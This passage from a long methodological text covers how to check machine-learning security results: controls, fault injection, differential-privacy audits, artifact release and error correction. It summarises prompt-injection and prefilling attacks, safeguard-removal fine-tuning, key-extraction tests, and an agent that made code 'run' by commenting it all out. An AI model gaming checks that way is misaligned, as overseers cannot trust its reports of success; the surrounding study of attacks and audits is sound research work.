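The formula also helps interpret a control that never uses the model. Ertan and colleagues ran a word-count classifier on their five kinds of text and got AUCs between 0.498 and 0.528. If they used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the highest AUC is 2.2 standard errors above chance. With five results, luck or a slight mismatch in the data could produce that, but the excess over chance is far too small to explain the Ratio attack's AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92 on their undefended LoRA models.

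The formula does not apply to AUCs well above 0.5, for which bootstrapping is the better choice. Neither method accounts for the variation from retraining the model. If the script loaded the wrong model, using more texts only reduces the standard error of that model's AUC.

### Fault injection

Researchers can test a check by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether the check detects the error. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed three results that looked clean only because the models weren't working.

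Kim and colleagues audited language models for a bug that gives a model access to tokens it is supposed to predict. Their test runs a model on two sequences that differ only in the last token and compares every layer's outputs at all earlier positions. In a correct model, those outputs are identical. As a positive control, they altered one layer so that it leaked information from later tokens, trying eight kinds of leak at three depths in each of eight models. The test detected all 192 leaks and identified the right layer each time. Inspecting the attention mask, the setting that is supposed to block later tokens, detected none of them.

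Three models from the Falcon-H1 family also showed no differences at any layer, normally a clean result, but the test missed all 24 faults injected as positive controls. Kim and colleagues confirmed that their fault-injecting code had run, then compared the models' final outputs for two different inputs. The outputs were identical even at the last position, where the inputs differed. As loaded on that machine, the models' outputs did not depend on their input. The output scores did not reveal the problem because they were of a normal size and varied from one position to the next.

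The loading software had warned about missing and incompatible components, but Kim and colleagues didn't establish whether these components caused the problem, and they draw no conclusion about whether the Falcon-H1 models themselves are correct. They now accept a clean result only when the positive control passes on the same loaded model. The same reasoning supports putting canaries inside a defended model.

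A positive control can also fail because the fault injection doesn't work. In later work by Kim and colleagues, a Falcon-H1 model responded to its input, but the injected faults had no effect because of the format in which its layers return results. A score of 0 out of 24 therefore means that the audit can't support a clean verdict, but it doesn't show whether the model or the injection caused the failure.

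The same technique works for membership inference. A researcher can introduce known errors one at a time and see which checks react:

| Deliberate fault | Do the four AUCs reveal it? | Does the loss check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model loaded in every run | Yes, the overfitted model scores 0.5 | Yes |
| Base model loaded only for the defended run | No, the defence looks perfect | Yes |
| Member labels shuffled | Yes, the overfitted model scores 0.5 | No |
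| Sign of the score reversed | Yes, the overfitted model scores near 0 | No |
| All weights trained when the paper describes LoRA | Usually not | No |
| Attack reads only the first 50 tokens of each text | Perhaps not | No, if the check reads whole texts |

#### Errors that every run shares

Controls are least likely to catch an error that affects every run in the same way. Suppose a study is meant to use LoRA, but its script trains every weight. The base model still has an AUC of 0.5, the undefended model leaks and the overfitted model has an AUC of 1, so all the controls pass. The number of trainable parameters would reveal the error, but the AUCs wouldn't unless the researcher knew what values LoRA usually gives.

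An attack script that mistakenly reads only the first 50 tokens is also hard to spot. An overfitted model has memorised those tokens too, so the attack's AUC on it may still be close to 1. On the undefended model, the error might lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.70, which is plausible, and on the defended model from 0.60 to 0.53. The defence would then look better than it is. A second script, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, could expose the error if the two scripts don't share the same faulty library.

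Kim and colleagues found that all their early tests shared an error: they used sequences of only 48 tokens. Some models process text in chunks, of 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, and the Transformers code for both contained a real leak between chunks. The early tests could not detect it because each sequence fitted into one chunk. In Nemotron-H, the difference was exactly zero at 128 tokens and 0.74 at 192. The injected faults could not have revealed that the test sequences were too short, because those faults work at any length. The leak also matters for membership inference, since the loss means little if a model can see the tokens it is predicting. It affects the code that runs when optional GPU components are missing, and Kim and colleagues did not test the faster version.

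### Auditing differential privacy

Differentially private training allows a more exact test because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any outcome, the probability when a given record is in the dataset must be at most e^ε times the probability when that record is left out, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound must hold with the two cases swapped.

One possible outcome is that an attack looks at the trained model and guesses "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of that guess is the true-positive rate (TPR), and if it wasn't, the false-positive rate (FPR). So the guarantee requires:

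TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Rearranging gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε. If an attack shows that ε must be higher than that limit, there is an error in the proof or the code. In the simplest audit, researchers train many models with a particular record and many without it, then attack each model once to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates used to calculate a lower limit on ε.

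The rates are only estimates, so the calculation needs confidence intervals. Suppose an attack outputs "member" for 5 of 100 models trained with the record and none of 100 trained without it. The estimated FPR is zero, and the formula gives an infinite ε. But the usual exact method, Clopper–Pearson, allows a TPR as low as 1.6 per cent and an FPR as high as 3.6 per cent. With those values the logarithm is negative, so the experiment proves nothing about ε.

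#### The 2022 case

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used such an audit to find a bug in Backpropagation Clipping, a new method for private training. Its developers had reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, which Tramèr and colleagues described as beating earlier methods by a factor of 30.

The audit added one mislabeled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner to the training data. To choose the image, Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 candidates with 1,000 models each. They used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold below which the attack would guess "member". They then discarded all these models because measuring the attack on the models used to design it would have overstated its success.

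For the final measurement they trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack guessed "member" for 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. Using the raw rates:

ln((0.04922 − 0.00001) / 0.00174) = 3.34

The confidence intervals put the TPR above 4,491 in 100,000 and the FPR below 274 in 100,000, with a chance of less than one in ten billion that this is wrong. The bound is then:

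ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = 2.79

The real ε was therefore more than ten times the claimed 0.21. If ε had been 0.21, the attack would have succeeded on at most about 216 models at the same false-positive rate. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that they trained far more models than necessary, and estimate that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence, in about eight hours on one GPU.

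The bug made the code add too little noise. Private training adds noise in proportion to the largest effect that one example can have on the gradient. The loss was an average over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's contribution was already divided by 4,096 before the code limited its size. The code then divided the limit by 4,096 again when it calculated the noise. With the audit's settings, one image could change a layer's gradient by up to 0.01, but the code added only enough noise to hide a change of 0.0000024.

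Tramèr and colleagues suggest a check for this kind of error that takes much less computation. If one example can change the gradient by at most s, a batch of B examples can't produce a gradient larger than B × s. The faulty code produced gradients above this limit. Using the correct value of s fixed the problem but added more noise, which made the models significantly less accurate. The Backpropagation Clipping team accepted the analysis and began correcting the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other privacy projects with very similar mistakes.

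#### Cheaper audits since 2022

Training 1,000 models is practical for MNIST but not for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduces the computation by testing many canaries in a single training run. A separate coin flip decides whether each canary goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and may skip uncertain cases.

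If δ is small enough to ignore, the guarantee limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1, the limit is 73.1 per cent, so out of 1,000 guesses an auditor should get no more than about 731 right on average. Getting 755 or more right would refute the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

Steinke and colleagues audited a classifier of small colour photographs with a proven ε of at most 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. They had access to the model's weights throughout training, and the canaries reduced its accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The gap between 1.8 and 4 may come from a weak attack or a cautious proof, so it doesn't indicate an error. But because of this gap, a bug would have to raise the real ε well above 4 before the audit could detect it.

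One-run audits are also weaker because canaries interfere with one another during training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents a way to choose canaries that interfere less, using as little as a hundredth of the computation of earlier methods, but it found that one-run audits still performed worse than audits with many runs.

Access to the source code allows a different kind of audit, which takes little compute and can also locate the bug. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a private algorithm on one dataset and record the output of each step that adds noise. They then run it on a dataset that differs by one record, replaying the recorded outputs instead of adding new noise. Code that works only from those outputs should behave identically both times. If it doesn't, it must be using the private data in some other way.

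The replay also measures how much the extra record changes the input to each noise-adding step, and compares that change with the maximum declared in the code. This comparison should catch the 2022 bug, where the declared maximum was 4,096 times too small. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 privacy violations. They propose running the test automatically whenever someone changes a library's code.

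The basic version of this test assumes that the noise-adding functions are correct, so a separate statistical test has to check them. The basic version can also miss an error that appears only with datasets nobody tried. Attacks on trained models can miss errors in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their chosen image had failed to expose a leak, another image might have exposed one, because the guarantee covers every possible record.

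## Releasing code and models so that others can check a result

Other people can check a result only if they have the files behind it. In the SOFT case, another team found faults using the public scripts, but couldn't tell from them which code and weights had produced the published table. That would require the exact code that produced the numbers and the models it trained.

### What a release needs

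Seven items would expose most of the errors described so far:

| Item | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| The commit that produced each table | Released scripts that differ from the code as run |
| Pinned library versions | A folder that loads as a different model, or an adapter that never trains, under another version |
| Configurations | Settings that differ from the paper, such as the rank of an adapter or the share of texts a defence rewrites |
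| Training logs | The wrong number of trainable parameters, or a loss that the saved model doesn't match |
| Full checkpoints with hashes | Missing weights, or an attack on the wrong model |
| Per-example attack scores | Scrambled labels, outputs matched to the wrong prompts, or one model attacked twice under two names |
| One command per table row | Wrong paths, steps done by hand, or numbers copied from an older run |

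Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, gives every saved state of a project an identifier called a commit. A paper that links only to a repository sends readers to whatever the code looks like today. A commit for each table fixes the version, as long as the researchers had saved all their changes before the run. The attack script can record this itself:

```
git rev-parse HEAD > run/commit.txt
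git status --porcelain > run/unsaved_changes.txt
pip freeze > run/packages.txt
sha256sum checkpoint/* > run/checkpoint.sha256
```

If Git ignores the run folder, unsaved_changes.txt should be empty. If it lists anything, the commit doesn't fully describe the code that ran. The packages file lists the installed Python libraries and their versions, but not the GPU or its driver.

The configuration should record the values that the script used after applying all defaults and command-line options. SOFT's README, for example, omits the share of texts to replace, which determines the strength of the defence. Limits on text length also matter. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found that about 49 per cent of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens. A vulnerability detector with its limit left at 512 tokens would cut off the end of those functions, and readers could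 not tell from its scores that this had happened.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash. If the training log, the release and the attack log all show the same hash, they refer to the same weights. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because saving identical weights with another library version can change the file's header. A reader who suspects that a 6.43 GB checkpoint is the unmodified base model should therefore compare the weights themselves.

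Per-example scores take little space. The main SOFT table has 180 results, each based on 2,000 texts, so a complete set would be 360,000 numbers, or about 1.4 MB in 32-bit precision. Anyone could use them to check whether the loss attack gave each text the same score under the base model and the defended one. If it did, the script had loaded the same weights twice. For attacks on a model's behaviour, the equivalent is a file with every prompt, the full response and the judge's verdict.

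The command for a table row should load the saved weights, run the attack and print the row. It can't expose an error in training, because that error has already affected the saved weights. Readers need the logs and the configuration to check the training.

### Two releases from 2026

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Small trained networks alter the model's internal state wherever the input comes from an untrusted source, so that the model treats instructions there as ordinary text. Penman releases the code, training texts and trained networks for the main experiments, so readers can repeat every evaluation in those experiments without training the networks themselves, which would take about 32 GPU-hours each. The defence network has 49 million parameters, or about 98 MB in 16-bit precision.

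Penman also repeated the evaluations with three random seeds. Every figure stayed within 0.4 percentage points for the defended model and 1.0 for the unmodified model. These seeds control only how the model picks its words, so the figures could differ by more if the defence were trained again. Penman did train it again on a Llama model, using an earlier mix of training data, and it also worked there.

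The paper documents every change that Penman made to other teams' benchmarks. One benchmark, SEP, tests whether a model answers a harmless question hidden in a text. Its published grader also counted a short answer as present when it appeared inside an unrelated word. Correcting this raised the defence's score from 97.2 to 98.8 per cent. Penman reports both figures so that readers can compare the result with earlier papers.

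In the other example, the released weights didn't match the paper. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, describes a defence against prefilling, an attack that writes the opening of the model's reply so that the model carries on in the same spirit. The defence is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state during the first few tokens of a response and stops the response if it looks harmful. The table gives the share of 40 attacks that the probe stopped:

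| Model | Reported | Released probe | Newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 12% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 92% | 82% |

For five other models, the released probes gave the reported results.

Mitra attributes the mismatch to changes in software libraries, but its appendices give inconsistent version numbers. One lists Transformers 5.5.4 as the current version, while the next lists 5.5.4 as the original version and 5.7.0 as the current one. The probes also cast doubt on this explanation. For the five models without a mismatch, the released and retrained probes have a cosine similarity of 1.00, which means they detect the same pattern. For Mistral, the similarity is only 0.21, even though both probes are for the same layer. A library update could cause this if it greatly changed that model's internal state, for instance through a different chat template. Alternatively,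 the released probe may have come from another training run. A hash of the probe in the original attack log would have shown whether the released probe was the one used in the attack.

According to a note on the second version of the paper, dated November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The percentages above are therefore poor evidence of how well the probe works. The mismatch is still instructive, because releasing only the training script would have hidden it. That script gives 80 per cent, close to the published figure.

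### What artifact badges certify

Many security conferences have a separate committee that examines the code, data and models behind a paper, which they call its artifact. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this practice began as a voluntary trial at a software engineering conference in 2011. The committee can award badges at three main levels:

- Available: other people can obtain the artifact.
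- Functional: the artifact is documented and complete, and it runs.
- Reproduced: the committee used the artifact to obtain the paper's main results.

Some conferences also have a "reusable" badge for artifacts that others can easily build on. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the functional and reusable badges show only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

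The SOFT scripts are public and they run, so they might well earn the first two badges. They could even earn the reproduced badge, depending on which rows the committee chose to check, because only the undefended model's results fail to reproduce.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that artifact evaluation committees often start work after a conference has accepted the papers, so a paper that fails the check usually misses out on a badge but is still published. Taking part is voluntary at many conferences. USENIX Security has stricter rules on availability. In its 2025 call for papers, it made sharing the default and required authors to justify anything they withheld, with a check of availability before the final version was due. In its 2026 call, it asks for an open-science appendix listing the artifacts. These rules make it more likely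 that readers can inspect the artifacts, but they don't require anyone to rerun the experiments.

Volunteer reviewers can repeat only what their hardware allows. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. Llama-3.2-3B therefore needs 51 GB before it processes any text. Heye and colleagues tested artifacts on V100 GPUs, which have at most 32 GB each. Loading the finished model for an attack takes only 6.4 GB, so a reviewer with a released checkpoint can rerun the attack on one modest GPU, but may not be able to check the training.

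Anonymous review may require authors to remove names, paths and other identifying details from their code before reviewers see it, so the edited copy is no longer exactly the code they ran.

Not everyone thinks a committee should check a paper's results. A panel at a 2023 workshop on operating systems agreed that artifact evaluation should concentrate on making artifacts available and reusable for future work. That is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it leaves someone else to check the results.

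The evidence on whether evaluation improves artifacts is mixed. One large study, described below, found no statistically significant improvement in availability or function after the main security conferences introduced evaluation committees. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites another study of security conferences in which evaluation raised the rate of successful reproduction. Both findings could be right, because committees may help participating authors fix their code without much effect on everyone else. Authors with well-organised code may also be more willing to take part.

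### How often code exists and runs

Daniel Olszewski and colleagues published the best-known count in 2023. They examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences, covering 2013 to 2022, and spent more than eight person-years on it. Heye and colleagues summarise the results:

| Outcome | Share of the 298 artifacts | Share of all 744 papers |
|---|---|---|
| The paper had an artifact | 100% | 40% |
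| The artifact ran | 46% | 18% |
| It gave the published results | 20% | 8% |

The last row assumes that the 20 per cent refers to all 298 artifacts, though the summary isn't entirely clear about this. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* puts the share that ran at 44 per cent, which makes little difference.

Some artifacts ran only after the researchers went beyond the instructions. Heye and colleagues used 311 artifacts from the same study, and only 82 (26 per cent) had worked with the README alone. Most of the papers predate current work on language models, and old code tends to fail because links break and libraries change. The figures reflect past practice and may not apply to papers from 2026.

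Evertz and colleagues looked at newer work, but they counted weaknesses in papers rather than missing code. They reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, including test data that leaks into training. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

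The most common pitfall was a failure to say exactly which model the experiment used. It affected 73.6 per cent of the papers throughout and another 12.5 per cent in part, and none of them discussed it. To see how much it matters, Evertz and colleagues gave several models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each. Two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the key in 4.6 and 16.1 per cent of attempts. For CodeLlama 7B, the result depended on where the files came from and on quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits:

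| Source of the CodeLlama 7B files | No quantisation | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| TheBloke | 19.4% | 58.2% |

If a paper names its model only as "4-bit CodeLlama 7B", either figure in the last column could apply. A hash of the model file would remove the ambiguity. If researchers can access a model only remotely, they can at least record its dated version.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) examines 22 recent studies of AI agents. It selected studies that had artifacts, so its sample can't show how common artifacts are. It also warns that an available artifact may still be incomplete or fail to run.

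None of these rates measures how often published results are wrong. A paper without code can be correct, and an artifact can fail because of a dead link or a missing GPU. Code that runs can also give a wrong result, as Sabre's first release did. A rerun may give different numbers just because of chance or a changed dataset. Estimating the error rate would require carefully rerunning a random sample of papers. The re-examinations in earlier sections aren't a random sample, because researchers tend to re-examine results that look important or suspicious.

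### Using language models to compare papers with code

Checking a whole codebase against a paper takes a person a long time, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) built *SciCoQA*, a test set that includes 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, from 72 papers. They drew 42 from public complaints in code repositories and 50 from papers that tried to reproduce earlier work. In one case, the code limited two values to between 0 and 1, a step the paper didn't mention. They also had a language model plant 543 artificial discrepancies in other projects.

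In one study, 22 models were given a paper and its code and asked to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 per cent of the real ones. Models did worst when the paper left out an important step that was in the code. In such cases nothing in the paper points to the missing step, and code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention. Performance also fell as the combined length of the paper and code grew.

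To measure false alarms, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked three models' reports on 20 papers. They pooled the 129 valid discrepancies and scored each model against the pool. The pool leaves out any discrepancy that nobody had already reported and none of the three models found, so the models' real detection rates are probably lower than those in the table.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve detection of mismatches between papers and code by dividing the work among several copies of a model, called agents. Some agents list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code. Others start from notable steps in the code and look for them in the paper, which helps find omissions that single models miss. This approach also creates more false alarms, because an agent may read too much into a vague sentence or report trivial code as a missing claim. *Dude* therefore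 has the agents question each other's interpretations for up to two rounds and filters out code that has little to do with the paper's contribution.

| System | Test | Discrepancies found | False alarms, share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 129 pooled | 51.2% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 129 pooled | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 129 pooled | 55.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 92 real | 58.7% | 8.5% |
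| GPT-5.4, several agents without the extra checks | 92 real | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with Dude | 92 real | 80.4% | 6.3% |

Dude found 74 of the 92 discrepancies and raised five false alarms. GPT-5.4 alone found 54, also with five false alarms. Dude used about 7 per cent more tokens. These counts leave out valid reports of discrepancies that were not among the 92. On 20 recent conference papers, Dude made 45 valid reports and GPT-5.4 alone made 29, with three invalid reports each. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those 20 papers contain, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

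The 80.4 per cent figure may be too high for a new paper. The complaints behind many of the 92 discrepancies are public, so newer models could have seen them in training. One of Dude's agents can also search the web, where it might find them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, which fits the idea that familiarity helps.

Their definition of a discrepancy also excludes plain bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper. Training an adapter and all the base weights when the paper describes full fine-tuning would probably count as a discrepancy. A save call that silently drops the trained weights might not, because it is a bug and no paper describes how it saves files. The detection rates therefore provide little evidence about the saving and loading errors that can turn a defended model back into the base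 model.

Heye and colleagues tried to automate a different step, running the code. Their agent reads the paper and the repository, types commands, reads the error messages and tries again. It used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. Of the 82 artifacts that people had run with the README alone, the agent set up 23 (28 per cent). It also reported success on 46 artifacts that people had not been able to run that way. Some of these may be real successes, but during development the agent once got a program to run without an error by turning all of its code into comments, so that it no longer did anything.

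They also built a filter that reads the paper and README to predict whether an artifact will run. They describe it as a way to discard hopeless cases early, since it kept 95 per cent of the artifacts that ran, but it also kept nearly all the others. Only 56 of the 130 artifacts ran, yet the filter passed 124, and three of the six it rejected were ones that ran.

Automated reports are useful as leads for a person to check. A report that lists no discrepancies is much weaker evidence, since even the best system missed about a fifth of the known ones.

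### Storage, private data and harmful models

Full checkpoints take up far more space than code. The main SOFT table needs 12 fine-tuned models, one defended and one undefended for each kind of text, which take up a manageable 77 GB or so in 16-bit precision. TamperBench's search is much larger, with 40 trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models, or about 6,700 fine-tuned models. If each were a full checkpoint with eight billion weights, they would fill more than 100 TB. The researchers could instead release the models behind the reported figures, along with the configuration, seed and scores of every trial. If they also published hashes of the remaining checkpoints, they could later share any of those files and show that it is the original.

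Releasing code and models is harder when the training data is private. Releasing an undefended model could expose the records under study, and a list of per-example scores with member labels shows which records were in the training set. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a team that can't share its data may still be able to share its code. The review recommends that authors state which parts they have released and why they withheld the rest, and describes this as more informative than a badge. The team can also run the same code on a public dataset and release everything from that run, which lets others check the code but not the numbers from the private data.

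Studies that remove a model's safeguards produce models that comply with harmful requests. Withholding these models' weights does little to stop a capable attacker if the base model is public and the paper describes a cheap attack. Withholding them matters more when the training was expensive or added dangerous knowledge. One compromise is to publish the code, logs and scores at once and give the weights only to reviewers or to researchers who apply for them. If a hash of the weights is published, reviewers can confirm that they received the model described in the paper. But most readers have to rely on a few people's judgement, and reviewers may lose access when the review ends.

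Running a stranger's code also carries a security risk. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study in which Rani and Rossow examined 509 artifacts from leading security conferences for insecure code. They judged that 41.6 per cent of the most common warnings could be a security concern in practical use. Artifact evaluation doesn't normally check for insecure code. Readers can limit the danger by running artifacts in an isolated environment, and authors can help by saving weights in the safetensors format, because older PyTorch checkpoints can execute code when loaded.

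### Correcting a published error

Someone who finds an error usually contacts the authors first. The most useful message includes the commit, the exact command, and both the new and published results, so that the authors can repeat the test in minutes. It should also ask for the original checkpoint or the per-example scores, since the released code may differ from the code that produced the published result. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that papers and code often diverge because someone updated the code later, simplified the text for readability, or wrote the paper without having written the code.

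Private contact can work quickly, as when the team behind the self-ensemble attack confirmed Fort's finding, but it can also lead to months of changing explanations, as in the Sabre case. If the exchange stalls, a public report at least warns people who are about to build on the result. A fair report includes the authors' reply or says that the critic asked for one.

Many reports of errors never reach the people who read the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 public issues (bug reports and questions that users post in a code repository) across 1,890 projects linked to papers and identified only 59 discrepancies between a paper and its code. Someone who reads the paper alone is unlikely to find one of these among thousands of installation problems. Authors who confirm an error should put a notice at the top of the README and in the paper.

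With a preprint, authors can do this themselves by posting a new version, and the old one stays online for comparison. In a note on the first page of the second version, Mitra withdraws support for the experiments, explains that a theoretical argument in the paper doesn't depend on them, and links to a list of known issues in the repository. But the rest of the paper is unchanged, so the abstract still claims that the defence reduced successful prefilling attacks to 0 out of 40 on all seven models. Anyone who copies that figure from a search result or an older summary will miss the warning. Replacing or marking the affected numbers wherever they appear would be safer.

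Authors usually can't change the published conference version of a paper, so they have to ask the publisher for a formal notice. An erratum corrects specific errors in a paper whose main conclusion still holds. One would suit the self-ensemble attack, which still worked after the correction. A retraction is a notice that readers should not rely on the findings, and either an honest mistake or misconduct can justify it. Retraction is the better choice when the error invalidates the main claim, for example when a defence turns out to give no protection.

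A correction notice should list the affected tables, the commit that contained the error and the commit that fixed it. The faulty code and checkpoints should stay online, clearly labelled as faulty. Later papers may have used them as a baseline, and their authors will need the old files to work out which comparisons have to change.
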